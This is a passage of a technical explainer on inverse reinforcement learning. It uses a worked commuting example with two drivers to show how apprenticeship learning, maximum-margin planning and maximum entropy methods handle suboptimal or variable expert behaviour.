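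A learner could also give up on matching. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* describes a method that picks one optimal policy for a suboptimal expert. A parameter α sets the weight on the designer's prior guess about the costs. In the paper's illustration, an α near zero selects the corner closest to the expert, and a higher α selects one that agrees better with the guess. Route 1 is the corner of the commuting square closest to Driver A. It matches neither her averages nor her behaviour, but she would choose it if she acted on her preferences.

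### The starting point decides the answer

Many policies can match the expert's feature expectations, but an algorithm returns only one of them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a randomly chosen policy, and in the commuting example that policy determines the result.

Suppose that the learner of Driver A's commute starts with Route 4. Its running point is (4,4), so the weights are (1,1) − (4,4) = (−3,−3) and the best route is Route 1. The step length is

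λ = (−4,−4)·(−3,−3) / ‖(−4,−4)‖² = 24/32 = ¾,

which takes the running point straight to (1,1). The learner stops after one step with ¾ Route 1 and ¼ Route 4. The earlier run, which began with Route 2, ended with ½ Route 1, ¼ Route 2 and ¼ Route 3. These are the two ends of the range for s. The table gives the result for every possible start.

| First policy | Match for Driver A | Match for Driver B |
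|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | ¾ Route 1, ¼ Route 4 | ½ Route 1, ½ Route 4 |
| Route 2 | ½ Route 1, ¼ Route 2, ¼ Route 3 | ½ Route 2, ½ Route 3 |
| Route 3 | ½ Route 1, ¼ Route 2, ¼ Route 3 | ½ Route 2, ½ Route 3 |
| Route 4 | ¾ Route 1, ¼ Route 4 | ½ Route 1, ½ Route 4 |
| Route 5 | Route 5 only | ⅔ Route 5, ⅓ Route 4 |

All ten entries are exact, and the max-margin version of the algorithm gives the same ten mixtures. Two of the starts reproduce Driver B's behaviour perfectly, so the algorithm does not always miss what the expert did. Starting from Route 5 gives the oddest result, a learner that matches Driver B by taking Route 5 on two mornings out of three.

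Driver A's route appears in the mixture only if the learner happens to start with it. Every policy added later is the best one for some non-zero weights, so it lies on the boundary, and Route 5 does not. Zahavy and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that Abbeel and Ng called this the projection algorithm, because optimisation specialists would class it as projection-free. Each step solves for the best policy under one linear reward, without projecting onto the achievable set. This takes little compute, but it means that an interior behaviour can never enter the mixture after the start. With five routes, a random start finds Driver A's behaviour one time in five. On a grid with 16,384 cells, the chance of starting with the expert's own policy is practically zero.

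### How the objection entered the literature

Ziebart and colleagues raised the problem in an extended abstract, observing that many policies can lead to the same feature counts. In their full 2008 paper, they also linked the problem to suboptimal behaviour and the need for mixtures. They concluded: "No method is proposed to resolve the ambiguity."

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues repeated the objection in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. They added that behaviour might look suboptimal because the agent is imperfect or because of "unobserved reward factors". They also came close to stating the zero-probability problem outright when they claimed that in their own model, unlike in a mixture of optimal behaviours, "training behavior will always have non-zero probability". Their remedy is to choose the most uncertain of all the distributions that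 match. Ziebart developed this remedy into a general technique in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010).

Abbeel and Ng do tell the user how to end up with one policy or one mixture, so the complaint that they propose no method needs some qualification. The user can either inspect the candidates or solve for the mixture closest to the expert's averages. But when several mixtures of the listed policies match exactly, all of them are at distance zero, and the second procedure gives no basis for choosing between them. Inspection could favour a policy that looks like the expert, but the list may not contain one. Ziebart and colleagues are right on the narrow point that nothing in the method steers it towards the demonstrated behaviour.

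*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, by Ziebart and colleagues, gives the best-known example of the problem, a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A learner can match both figures by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. Fragkiadaki's slides for a Carnegie Mellon course, *Maximum Entropy Inverse RL, Adversarial imitation learning*, repeat the example almost word for word about a decade later.

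The example makes the flaw easy to remember, but it depends on the list of features being short. If the learner also had to match the driver's mileage on local roads, the match would fail, because avoiding the interstate on all but one trip would push its local mileage far above the driver's. Driver A's case is less dramatic but more instructive, because Routes 1 to 4 are all routes that someone might sensibly choose.

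### One policy instead of a mixture

Syed, Bowling and Schapire's construction turns any mixture into a single randomised policy with the same occupancy measure. In the original commute, this doesn't restore the expert's behaviour, because the driver decides only once. But suppose Routes 1 to 4 pass through the same junction halfway. Before the junction, the driver chooses between a road with four bridges and one with none, and after it, between a road with four tolls and a free one. Route 5 stays separate the whole way.

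The mixture of ¾ Route 1 and ¼ Route 4 uses the bridge road on a quarter of trips and the toll road on a quarter of trips, always together. The single policy uses each road equally often, but at the junction it draws again without regard to how the car got there. Its trips therefore have the probabilities

Route 1 has probability ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, Route 2 has ¼ × ¾ = 3/16, Route 3 has ¾ × ¼ = 3/16, and Route 4 has ¼ × ¼ = 1/16.

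The averages are still (1,1), but the trips are different. This is the match with s = 1/16. The other mixture from the table, with ½ Route 1 and a quarter each of Routes 2 and 3, also uses each road on a quarter of trips, so it converts into the same policy. In this network, starting from Route 2 instead of Route 4 makes no difference after the conversion. Route 5 still has probability zero, because neither mixture turns onto that road.

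Converting the mixture to a single policy helps for Driver B. The even mixture of Routes 1 and 4 becomes a policy that takes each of the four routes a quarter of the time, so the two routes he drives now have positive probability. The single policy can produce a trajectory if and only if, at every state along it, some member of the mixture reaches that state and takes the required action. Conversion never removes a trajectory and often adds some. But if the expert uses even one road that no member of the mixture uses, every trip along that road still has zero probability.

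### Performing as well as the expert and behaving like the expert

If Driver A's reward is a weighted sum of bridges and tolls, a learner that matches the driver's averages earns the same expected reward even if it never takes Route 5. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge in their 2008 paper that matching is both necessary and sufficient for equal performance when the reward is linear in the features. The previous section showed why it is sufficient. It is necessary because the learner doesn't know the weights. If its averages differed from the expert's by a vector v, an expert whose weights pointed in the direction of v would earn a different reward from the learner's.

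Behaving like the expert is a stronger requirement: the learner must produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. A learner that does this performs as well as the expert under any reward, linear or not. But a learner can perform as well as the expert without behaving the same way, as Driver A's case shows. Much of the disagreement comes from different aims. Abbeel and Ng wanted a controller that performs well, so reproducing Driver A's preference for Route 5 would be pointless, since she would be better off on Route 1. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict what drivers would do.

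The failure is serious for prediction. One use Ziebart and colleagues have in mind is warning drivers about traffic problems on their route without asking where they are going. A system that relied on either of Driver A's matching mixtures would warn her about roads she never uses but not about the one she is on.

The usual score for such predictions is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to what people did. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single trip on Route 5 gives the mixture the worst possible score, even if it predicted a thousand other trips well. Ziebart and colleagues reverse the sign, use base 2 and interpret the score as the average number of bits needed to record the behaviour. This average is 2.32 bits per trip for an uninformed model that gives each of the five routes a probability of ⅕, and infinite for the mixture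 that matches Driver A's averages perfectly.

Adding a little noise would make the score finite. If the learner picks a route at random on 1% of mornings and follows the matching mixture on the rest, its averages move only from 1 to 1.008, and Route 5, Driver A's usual route, gets a probability of 0.2%. The score is then about 9 bits per trip, which is still much worse than uniform guessing.

Zero probabilities cause further errors when the learner uses them to infer a goal. In their 2009 paper, Ziebart and colleagues predict a driver's destination from the first part of the trip with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each destination by the probability of the observed roads given that destination, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the prior probability that Driver A is going to the office is 90%, and that she is going to the airport is 10%. She turns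 onto the road for Route 5, which people heading for the airport use one time in a hundred. The matching mixture gives that road zero probability for people going to the office. The office then scores 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the airport 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the learner is certain that she is going to the airport. With her true habits in the model, the office would have a probability of 99.9%. The learner would reach the same wrong conclusion from any prior that gave the airport some chance. If the model gave the road zero probability for both destinations, Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero and give no answer.

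A user who cares only about reward may still care about more than its average. With a reward of −1 for each bridge and each toll, Driver A gets −2 every morning. A matching mixture also averages −2, but with a variance of 4 + 32s. At s = ¼ the variance is 12, because the learner gets 0 on three mornings out of four and −8 on the other. Suppose each bridge and each toll adds three minutes, and the driver has 15 minutes to spare. Driver A loses six minutes each day and is never late. The learner with s = ¼ loses 24 minutes on one morning in four and is late on those mornings, while the learner with s = 0 never loses more than 12 minutes and so is never late either. The matching guarantee does not cover lateness, because lateness depends on the total for a single trip and is not a linear function of the features.

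The fluctuations partly even out over many trips if the learner draws a new policy for each one. Abbeel and Ng's mixtures draw a policy once per trajectory, but in a discounted problem a trajectory may never end. A car that draws a bad policy at the start of such a trajectory keeps it, and the match with the expert holds only when averaged over the possible draws.

The remaining danger is that the reward depends on something outside the features. Suppose that Route 5 passes a bakery, and that stopping there is worth 3 to Driver A. Her route then earns −2 + 3 = 1, more than any other, so she was never suboptimal. A learner that matches her bridges and tolls without taking Route 5 still earns −2 because it misses the bakery. This is the second of the two causes that Ziebart and colleagues named in 2009, a factor that the learner does not observe. Avoiding Route 5 would lower her reward by 3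 every morning if she goes for the bakery, but would not change it if the route is only a bad habit. Her feature averages are (1,1) in both cases, so the learner cannot distinguish them.

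## Why does maximum-margin planning break down when the expert is imperfect?

Feature matching discards each trip after adding up its features, so a learner can match the totals perfectly without ever taking Driver A's only route. Maximum-margin planning instead searches for a reward under which the expert's route scores higher than every other route, then plans with that reward. When such a reward exists, the learner ends up with one reward and one plan, so it does not have to choose a mixture.

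Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, developed the method for outdoor robots. A robot's perception software produces maps of elevation, slope, vegetation and so on, and its planning software needs a cost for crossing each cell of the map. Engineers usually tuned these costs by hand, and Ratliff and colleagues proposed to learn them from example paths instead. (A cost is simply a negative reward.)

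### The program

Each training example i consists of a map, with its own start and goal, and the path yᵢ that the expert chose there. Write fᵢ(y) for the feature totals of any path y on that map. The designer also supplies a loss Lᵢ(y), which measures how bad it would be to take y when the expert took yᵢ. The method then solves a quadratic program:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ βᵢ ζᵢ^q

subject to, for every example i,

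w·fᵢ(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over y of [ w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y) ].

Without ζᵢ, the constraint requires the expert's path to beat every other path by at least that path's loss. The required margin is small for a path that differs from the expert's by one street and large for a path through a building. The program minimizes the size of the weights subject to this constraint, which serves the same purpose as Ng and Russell's cap on the size of the reward.

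The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which example i may fall short of its margin. C sets how heavily slack is penalized, βᵢ adjusts for differences in example length, and q is 1 or 2, depending on whether the penalty grows with the slack or with its square. The slack penalty also counts heavily against the all-zero reward. Under that reward every path scores zero, so the expert's path has no lead over the others and each example needs slack equal to its entire margin.

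For path planning, a natural loss is the number of states on the learner's path that the expert did not visit. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results after smoothing this count so that a path close to the expert's has a small loss. Any loss has to be a sum over states and actions, so that a planner can treat it as extra reward.

The maximum in the constraint runs over every possible path, and there are far too many to list. Ratliff and colleagues replace it with one unknown value per state and one linear inequality per state and action. A network the size of Pittsburgh's still needs about 900,000 inequalities per trip, and their practical algorithm avoids solving the program.

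### Learning by comparing two plans

The program never buys more slack than it needs, so ζᵢ always equals the shortfall

hᵢ(w) = max over y of [ w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y) ] − w·fᵢ(yᵢ).

This is the hinge term, named after the shape of its graph, which is flat at zero while the expert's path has its full margin and rises once it does not. Putting hᵢ in place of the slack and dividing by C leaves a single function to minimise:

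c(w) = (1/n) Σ βᵢ hᵢ(w)^q + ‖w‖²/(2C).

The function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, but it has kinks where the best path changes. Ordinary gradient descent needs a single slope at every point, so Ratliff and colleagues use the subgradient method, which can use any of the slopes that meet at a kink. With q = 1, each step works as follows.

1. Add the loss to the current reward, which makes the places the expert avoided more attractive than they really are.
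2. Run a planner on the result. Its best path is the loss-augmented plan.
3. Subtract the expert's feature totals from the plan's.
4. Move the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, and shrink them slightly.

If the plan crosses more bridges than the expert did, the weight on bridges goes down. The original paper compares how often the plan and the expert visit each state and action, which is equivalent once those visit counts are multiplied by the features. An example stops changing the weights when the plan is the same as the expert's path, at which point the expert's path scores best even with the handicap.

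With a fixed step size, the weights quickly get close to the minimum but may keep moving around it without settling. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, the weights converge to the minimum, but more slowly.

The max-margin step in apprenticeship learning looks similar, but it compares the expert only with the policies found so far and uses the weights to find the next policy. In maximum-margin planning, the weights are the final output, and the robot will use them on maps that have no demonstrations.

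### Paths on satellite and laser maps

The experimental results in the 2006 paper are mostly pictures. The first experiment took its features from a single satellite image, whose colours were sorted into five classes and then blurred to indicate what was nearby. After training on just one example path that followed a road, the planner followed roads in a different part of the image, and after training on one that kept to the trees, it hid there instead.

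The second experiment used laser data from a helicopter flight. Ratliff and colleagues report that, on terrain held out from training, the learned path often matched the expert's well and, where it did not, still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Two alternatives to maximum-margin planning did worse on the same data. One was a classifier that predicted the next move from local features. It was right 70% to 85% of the time but produced poor paths. A classifier this accurate can still produce poor paths because errors accumulate. At 85% accuracy with independent errors, only about 4% of 20-step paths would be entirely correct. The other learned costs from regions that a trainer had labelled by hand as low, medium or high. Its paths were clearly worse than those from maximum-margin planning, even though the trainer had already seen the cost maps that maximum-margin planning produced.

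These results support the method for its intended use, but they provide little evidence about how it handles imperfect experts, because a designer drew the example paths to show what the robot should do. The paper also doesn't compare the method with feature matching.

Ratliff and colleagues claim that maximum-margin planning assumes less than feature matching. They describe feature matching as suited to cases where the expert acts near-optimally and the learner can nearly match the expert's feature expectations. They call these assumptions strong because such a match guarantees so much. Maximum-margin planning only tries to copy the expert's output, and does not assume that the expert has a reward.

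Nothing in the maximum-margin program depends on why the expert chose a path, but its margin constraints hold without slack only if a single reward makes every demonstrated path score clearly better than the alternatives. The main performance guarantee in Ratliff and colleagues' 2006 paper requires such a reward, whereas Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't need a near-optimal expert. The 2006 guarantee covers a learner that plans one trip at a time and sees the correct path afterwards. If some fixed weights would have met the full margin on every trip, the learner's total loss over n trips grows no faster than √(n(1 + ln n)), up to a constant, so its average loss per trip tends to zero. Without such weights, Ratliff and colleagues mention only a weaker, relative guarantee.

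### Driver A gets the zero reward

Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2008 that maximum-margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than the alternatives. They did not work through an example of these drawbacks, but Driver A's commute is small enough to show one exactly.

She takes Route 5, with one bridge and one toll. Let the loss be 1 for each of the other four routes and 0 for Route 5, and write a and b for the weights on bridges and tolls. The hinge term is the largest of the loss-augmented scores, minus her own score of a + b. Now take the scores of Routes 1, 2 and 3, which are 0 + 1, 4a + 1 and 4b + 1, and average them with weights ½, ¼ and ¼:

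½(0 + 1) + ¼(4a + 1) + ¼(4b + 1) − (a + b) = 1.

The weights have cancelled, because (1,1) is itself an average of the alternatives. The largest score is at least as big as any average of the scores, so the hinge term is at least 1 whatever a and b are. At a = b = 0 it is exactly 1. Therefore, with β = 1,

c(w) ≥ 1 + ‖w‖²/(2C),

and the two sides are equal only when w is zero. The all-zero reward is the unique best answer, and raising the price of slack does not change it. Her actual reward, −1 for each bridge and each toll, does much worse. Under it Route 1 beats her route by 2, and the hinge term is 3.

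Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge in their 2009 paper that maximum-margin planning resolves the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning by giving a unique solution. For Driver A, however, that solution is the degenerate reward that made the problem ambiguous. Chen, Monfort and colleagues similarly point out in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* that noisy behaviour may leave only degenerate rewards as valid explanations.

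The table shows how the algorithm reaches these weights step by step. It uses a step size of 0.1, leaves out the slight shrinking of the weights, and breaks the initial tie in favour of Route 4.

| Step | Weights on bridges and tolls | Loss-augmented plan | Plan's features minus hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | Route 4 | (3, 3) |
| 2 | (−0.3, −0.3) | Route 1 | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | (−0.2, −0.2) | Route 1 | (−1, −1) |
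| 4 | (−0.1, −0.1) | Route 1 | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (0, 0) | Route 4 | (3, 3) |

After four steps the weights are back at their starting values, and they will repeat this cycle forever unless the steps get smaller. During the cycle the planner picked Route 1 three times and Route 4 once, which is the same mixture of ¾ Route 1 and ¼ Route 4 that apprenticeship learning found when it started from Route 4. The mixtures match because the weights can return to their starting values only if the plans' features average out to the expert's.

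### Driver B gets it too

Driver B alternates between Routes 2 and 3. The hinge term is at least 4b + 1 − 4a on Route 2 mornings, which is Route 3's contribution, and at least 4a + 1 − 4b on Route 3 mornings, which is Route 2's. These bounds add up to 2, so the average hinge term is at least 1, and again only the zero reward achieves the minimum, c.

Ratliff and colleagues also allow a whole policy to serve as one example. Suppose the learner receives Driver B's policy as one example, with a loss of 1 for Routes 1, 4 and 5 and 0 for the two routes he uses. His feature expectations are (2,2), which is also the average of the feature counts for Routes 1 and 4, so the hinge term is still at least 1 and the learned weights are still zero.

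The argument for alternate mornings only compared the two routes with each other, so it applies to any two options that someone chooses equally often in the same situation, even if both are optimal. With a loss of 1 for taking the other street, the method returns the zero reward even for the man with two equally long walks to the station. Maximum-margin planning therefore has trouble with variable behaviour even when that behaviour is optimal.

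### One failure behind both methods

The ¾ and ¼ in Driver A's cycle are an example of a general connection between maximum-margin planning and feature matching. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) proves a version of this connection for problems in which every option has its own score. A small extension, using linear programming duality, covers rewards built from shared features.

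Leave out the penalty on the size of w, and set q and every βᵢ to 1. For each example i, let Qᵢ(y) be a set of probabilities over the possible paths. The best single path scores as highly as any mixture of paths, so the maximum over paths equals the maximum over Qᵢ. The average hinge term is then

max over Q of { (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y Qᵢ(y) Lᵢ(y) + w·[ (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y Qᵢ(y) fᵢ(y) − (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(yᵢ) ] }.

The learner chooses w to make this as small as possible. Duality lets the two choices change places, so that Q comes first and w second. If the square bracket is anything other than zero, some w makes the whole expression as negative as one likes. Q must therefore make the bracket zero, and the bracket is zero exactly when the mixtures' average features equal the expert's. Only the loss is left:

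smallest average hinge term = largest expected loss among feature-matching mixtures.

The exchange is legitimate because at least one match always exists, the expert's own behaviour, and the loss cannot grow without limit.

For Driver A, the expected loss of a match is 1 − q, where q is now the probability that the match gives to Route 5. Some perfect matches never take her route, so q can be 0, the loss can reach its maximum of 1, and her hinge term cannot fall below 1. Apprenticeship learning may return one of these matches, depending on where it starts, but maximum-margin planning scores every reward against the worst of them.

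With one demonstrated path and a positive loss for all others, the hinge term can reach zero only if nothing else matches that path's feature counts. The commuter who dislikes bridges and tolls but always takes Route 2 meets this condition. The method finds weights of ¼ on bridges and −¼ on tolls, under which Route 2 wins by the full margin. These weights predict her route perfectly but wrongly imply that she likes bridges. So the method can still fit an expert whose consistent mistakes put her at a corner of the achievable set, even though the preferences it infers are wrong.

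Each of Driver B's trips gets its own mixture, and only the overall average has to match. The worst match takes Route 3 on the mornings he takes Route 2, and vice versa. It gets his features and the proportions of each route right, but every prediction wrong.

### When the loss decides the reward

Duality also gives the condition for the collapse to zero. At w = 0, an example's hinge term equals its largest loss. Zero is therefore optimal exactly when some feature-matching mixture uses only paths with the largest loss on their map. This condition is easy to satisfy when losses are equal, as in the examples so far. A graded loss can prevent the collapse, but the result is not necessarily better.

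Suppose Routes 1 to 4 share no roads with Route 5, and the loss counts road segments off Driver A's path. The answer then depends on how many segments each route has. The weights below minimise the hinge term with no penalty on their size. Adding the penalty can shrink them but does not change their signs.

| Segments on Routes 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Learned weights on bridges and tolls | Planned route |
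|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4, 6 | (−½, −½) | Route 1 |
| 6, 4, 4, 2 | (½, ½) | Route 4 |

The first row looks like a success because Driver A does dislike bridges and tolls. In the second row, avoiding them means taking a longer route, which is at least as plausible for a real town. The learned reward now favours bridges and tolls, so the method sends her over four of each, the worst route available to her. Her behaviour and preferences are the same in both rows. The sign of the reward comes entirely from the loss, which requires the widest margin over whichever route has the most segments.

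Prior knowledge gives some protection. Ratliff and colleagues let the designer prevent features from carrying positive reward by setting any positive weight to zero. This constraint leaves the reward in the first row unchanged and replaces the backwards reward in the second with zero.

### Forty, thirty, thirty

Driver B's problem is well known in classification theory. A loss function is Fisher consistent if minimising it always leads to the best possible predictions, given unlimited data and a learner that can assign any score to each option. When predictions are judged only by accuracy, the best prediction is the most common option.

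Consider a driver who takes three routes on 40%, 30% and 30% of mornings, and give each route its own score. With all scores at zero, the hinge term is 1 every morning. Now raise the score of the 40% route by t, where t is at most 1. The hinge term falls to 1 − t on the mornings she takes it and rises to 1 + t on the others, for an average of

0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t.

Maximum-margin planning leaves all three routes tied, because scoring the most common route above the others makes the objective worse and no other scores improve on the tie. Over 100 mornings, a predictor can choose the three routes 40, 30 and 30 times, as often as she takes them, and be wrong every time. On the 40 mornings when she takes the most common route, it predicts each of the others 20 times. On the 30 mornings when she takes either of the other routes, it predicts the most common route 20 times and the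 remaining one 10 times. By the duality result, the hinge term therefore cannot average less than 1. A planner that breaks the tie at random is right a third of the time, whereas one that always chose the most common route would be right 40% of the time.

For an option chosen with probability p, the average changes by 1 − 2p for each unit of t, so favouring that option lowers the average only if p is more than a half. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, established conditions for consistency in this family of methods, and later papers credit him with the one-half rule. With two options, the more common one always has a probability of at least a half, so the original two-class support vector machine does not have this problem. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, warn that consistency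 can be lost when moving from two classes to many. According to *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions* (2020), they and Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, showed that this happens with the kind of hinge term used here. Chen and colleagues extend this result to maximum-margin planning, since a classification problem is a planning problem with one time step.

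A different loss rarely helps. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that, with more than two options, the max-margin approach can be consistent only if the loss is a distance of a restrictive kind. Distances along the branches of a tree qualify, but a count of mismatches along a sequence does not if any position can take more than two values. However, any loss that is a distance works when one option has at least half the probability.

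Several repairs exist for classifiers. Liu proposed bounding the scores or capping the hinge term so that one bad example cannot add too much to the loss. Nowak-Vila and colleagues restrict the alternatives over which the maximum is taken. *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014) points out that the logarithmic loss avoids this problem, because predicting the true probabilities, here 40%, 30% and 30%, minimizes it.

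### How much does this matter in practice?

The one-half rule can also help the method. Suppose a third driver takes Route 1 on nine mornings in ten and Route 5 on the tenth. Weights of −½ on bridges and tolls give Route 1 its full margin, so the hinge term is zero on the nine mornings. It is 2 on the tenth, which gives an average of 0.2, compared with 1 for the zero reward. The method therefore treats the tenth morning as an error, absorbs it as slack and recovers a sensible reward. Competent demonstrators probably resemble this driver, who slips only a minority of the time, more than they resemble Driver A.

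Training on many maps can help even with Driver A. Suppose half of her recorded trips are Saturday drives, when she takes a free road without bridges instead of one with four bridges and four tolls. Weights of −⅛ on each feature satisfy the Saturday margin and raise the commute's hinge term only to 1.25. The average hinge term is then 0.625, so the zero reward is no longer the best answer. Under the learned reward, Route 1 is her best route to work. This result is useful for planning well on her behalf but wrong as a prediction of what she does.

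One can also read a flat reward as an abstention. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) shows that if a classifier trained with the hinge loss can abstain when its top scores are close, it gives the right answer where one class dominates and abstains where none does. A route planner would need a comparable rule, such as handing the choice back to a person. The 2006 algorithm has no such rule, so under a flat reward it returns whichever path its search happens to select.

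Maximum-margin planning has had mixed results on real and simulated data. On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, it predicted 75.3% of the distance driven, against 72.4% for a planner that always takes the fastest route, so it still learned something from pooled and noisy data. Chen and colleagues trained several methods to pan a camera as a human operator had done at high-school basketball games. Maximum-margin planning did so badly, even compared with linear regression, that they left it off their bar charts. It also had higher losses than their own method in every version of a grid-world test, where the demonstrator's costs included a random part that the features did not capture. Neither test shows that the collapse caused these results.

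In later work from the same group, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extended the method to build new features as it learns, using simple classifiers or regressions to capture what the current features miss. The paper applied this to outdoor navigation and legged robots. A new feature such as "exactly one bridge" would distinguish Route 5 from the other four and give Driver A's habit a margin. No feature of the routes can do this for Driver B, because the same reward would have to put Route 2 clearly ahead of Route 3 one morning and clearly behind it the next.

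## How far does the maximum entropy method repair the failure?

Apprenticeship learning returns whichever match its starting policy leads to, and maximum-margin planning scores every reward against the worst match. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues kept the matching condition and added a rule that selects the match with the highest entropy. The rule applies the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still teaches it as an answer to the ill-posed inverse problem.

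### The most uncertain match

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. If trajectory τ has probability p(τ), the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ).

Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Driver A's own behaviour, Route 5 every morning, has an entropy of 0 bits. The mixture of ¾ Route 1 and ¼ Route 4 has 0.81 bits, and the mixture of ½ Route 1, ¼ Route 2 and ¼ Route 3 has 1.5 bits. All three match her averages, but the highest entropy of any matching distribution is 2.03 bits, and only one distribution reaches it. If two did, their average would also match her averages and would have a higher entropy, because averaging two different distributions of equal entropy always increases it.

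Ziebart and colleagues justify the maximum entropy rule by arguing that any other distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated features would favour some paths over others without a basis in those features.

To find the most uncertain match, we want the largest H(p) subject to two conditions, that the expected feature totals Σ p(τ) f(τ) equal the expert's averages μ_E and that the probabilities add up to 1. The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each condition, here a list w for the features and a number λ for the total:

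−Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + w·(Σ p(τ) f(τ) − μ_E) + λ(Σ p(τ) − 1).

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0.

The terms −1 and λ are the same for every trajectory, so they only fix the scale of the probabilities. The solution is

p(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ)).

The multipliers in w act as reward weights, even though the problem contained no reward. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72. If the weights are finite, every trajectory has a positive probability.

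The formula also makes it possible to test the all-zero reward, which earlier methods could never rule out. With zero weights, the formula predicts that the driver takes every route equally often, and a record of her trips can count against that prediction.

### Fitting the weights

One can reach the same answer from the other direction. Assume from the start that people choose trajectories according to the exponential formula, then pick the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. This is maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a statistical model. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

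L(w) = w·μ_E − log Z(w),

and its slope with respect to the weights is

μ_E − Σ p(τ) f(τ),

the expert's average feature counts minus the model's. The slope reaches zero exactly when the features match. Since L is concave, climbing it cannot end on a false peak.

Maximum-margin planning compares the expert with a single plan, whereas the maximum entropy method compares the expert with an average over every trajectory. The term log Z(w) behaves like a smoothed maximum, so the objective is differentiable everywhere. The designer also does not have to supply a loss function.

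Listing every trajectory is impossible on a real map, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the averages in two passes. The backward pass gives each state a number, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to continue from there. Each state's number is computed from those of its neighbours, and an action's probability is its share of the sum. The forward pass then spreads the starting probability through the network and computes the expected number of visits to each state.

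The sum can be infinite even if every step has a negative reward. If the number of possible paths doubles with each extra step, the sum is finite only when the reward per step is below −ln 2, or about −0.69. Otherwise there are so many long paths that together they outweigh the direct ones.

### What the two drivers get

Driver A's averages are the same for bridges and tolls, so both features have the same weight w. Write y for exp(4w). The exponentials for Routes 1 to 5 are then 1, y, y, y² and √y, and an average of one bridge requires

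4y + 4y² + √y = 1 + 2y + y² + √y.

Route 5 contributes √y to both sides, so those terms cancel, leaving 3y² + 2y − 1 = 0. The positive solution is y = ⅓, so w = −(ln 3)/4, or about −0.275 per bridge or toll. The same calculation for Driver B gives a weight of about +0.055.

| Route | Driver A takes it | Model for Driver A | Driver B takes it | Model for Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | never | 42.5% | never | 16.2% |
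| Route 2 | never | 14.2% | 50% | 20.2% |
| Route 3 | never | 14.2% | 50% | 20.2% |
| Route 4 | never | 4.7% | never | 25.3% |
| Route 5 | always | 24.5% | never | 18.1% |

For Driver A, the repair works as Ziebart and colleagues intended. Her route had zero probability in most of the earlier matches and now has 24.5%. The prediction score falls from infinity to 2.03 bits per trip, a little better than the 2.32 bits of uniform guessing. When she turns onto the Route 5 road, the learner now gives a 99.5% probability that she is going to the office, whereas before it gave 100% to the airport.

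Yet the model's most likely route is Route 1, which Driver A never drives. The model gives the same five probabilities to every driver whose averages are (1,1), including one who takes Route 1 on three mornings out of four and Route 4 on the fourth. The method chooses one point in the triangle of matches without any information about which point is true. Under the fitted model, Driver A's record of ten mornings in a row on Route 5 has a probability of about one in 1.3 million. Fitting does not reveal this problem, because the averages match perfectly.

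The method predicts Driver B's routes less well. It gives the two routes he takes a combined probability of 40%, and the route it rates most likely is one he never takes. Its score for him is 2.31 bits, which is barely better than guessing, while knowing his two routes would bring the score down to 1 bit.

The weights are easier to use for planning than the zero reward that maximum-margin planning gave Driver A. With −0.275 on both features, her best plan is Route 1, which is right for someone who dislikes bridges and tolls. However, a driver who enjoys both, and takes Route 5 out of habit, would get the same weights, and Route 1 would be her worst option. The sign of the weights depends on how a driver compares with one who picks among the five routes at random, who would average 1.8 bridges and 1.8 tolls. Driver A is below these averages, so her weights are negative, and Driver B is above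 them, so his are positive.

### The worst-case guarantee

Driver A's 2.03 bits does not depend on how she produces her averages. Under the exponential formula, the score for a trip is

−log p(τ) = log Z(w) − w·f(τ),

which is linear in the features. Its average is therefore the same for every behaviour that matches μ_E. Now consider any other prediction. If the driver's true behaviour happened to be the maximum entropy distribution itself, that other prediction would score worse than 2.03 bits, because the true probabilities always have the best expected score. No other prediction can therefore guarantee 2.03 bits or better against every behaviour with these averages.

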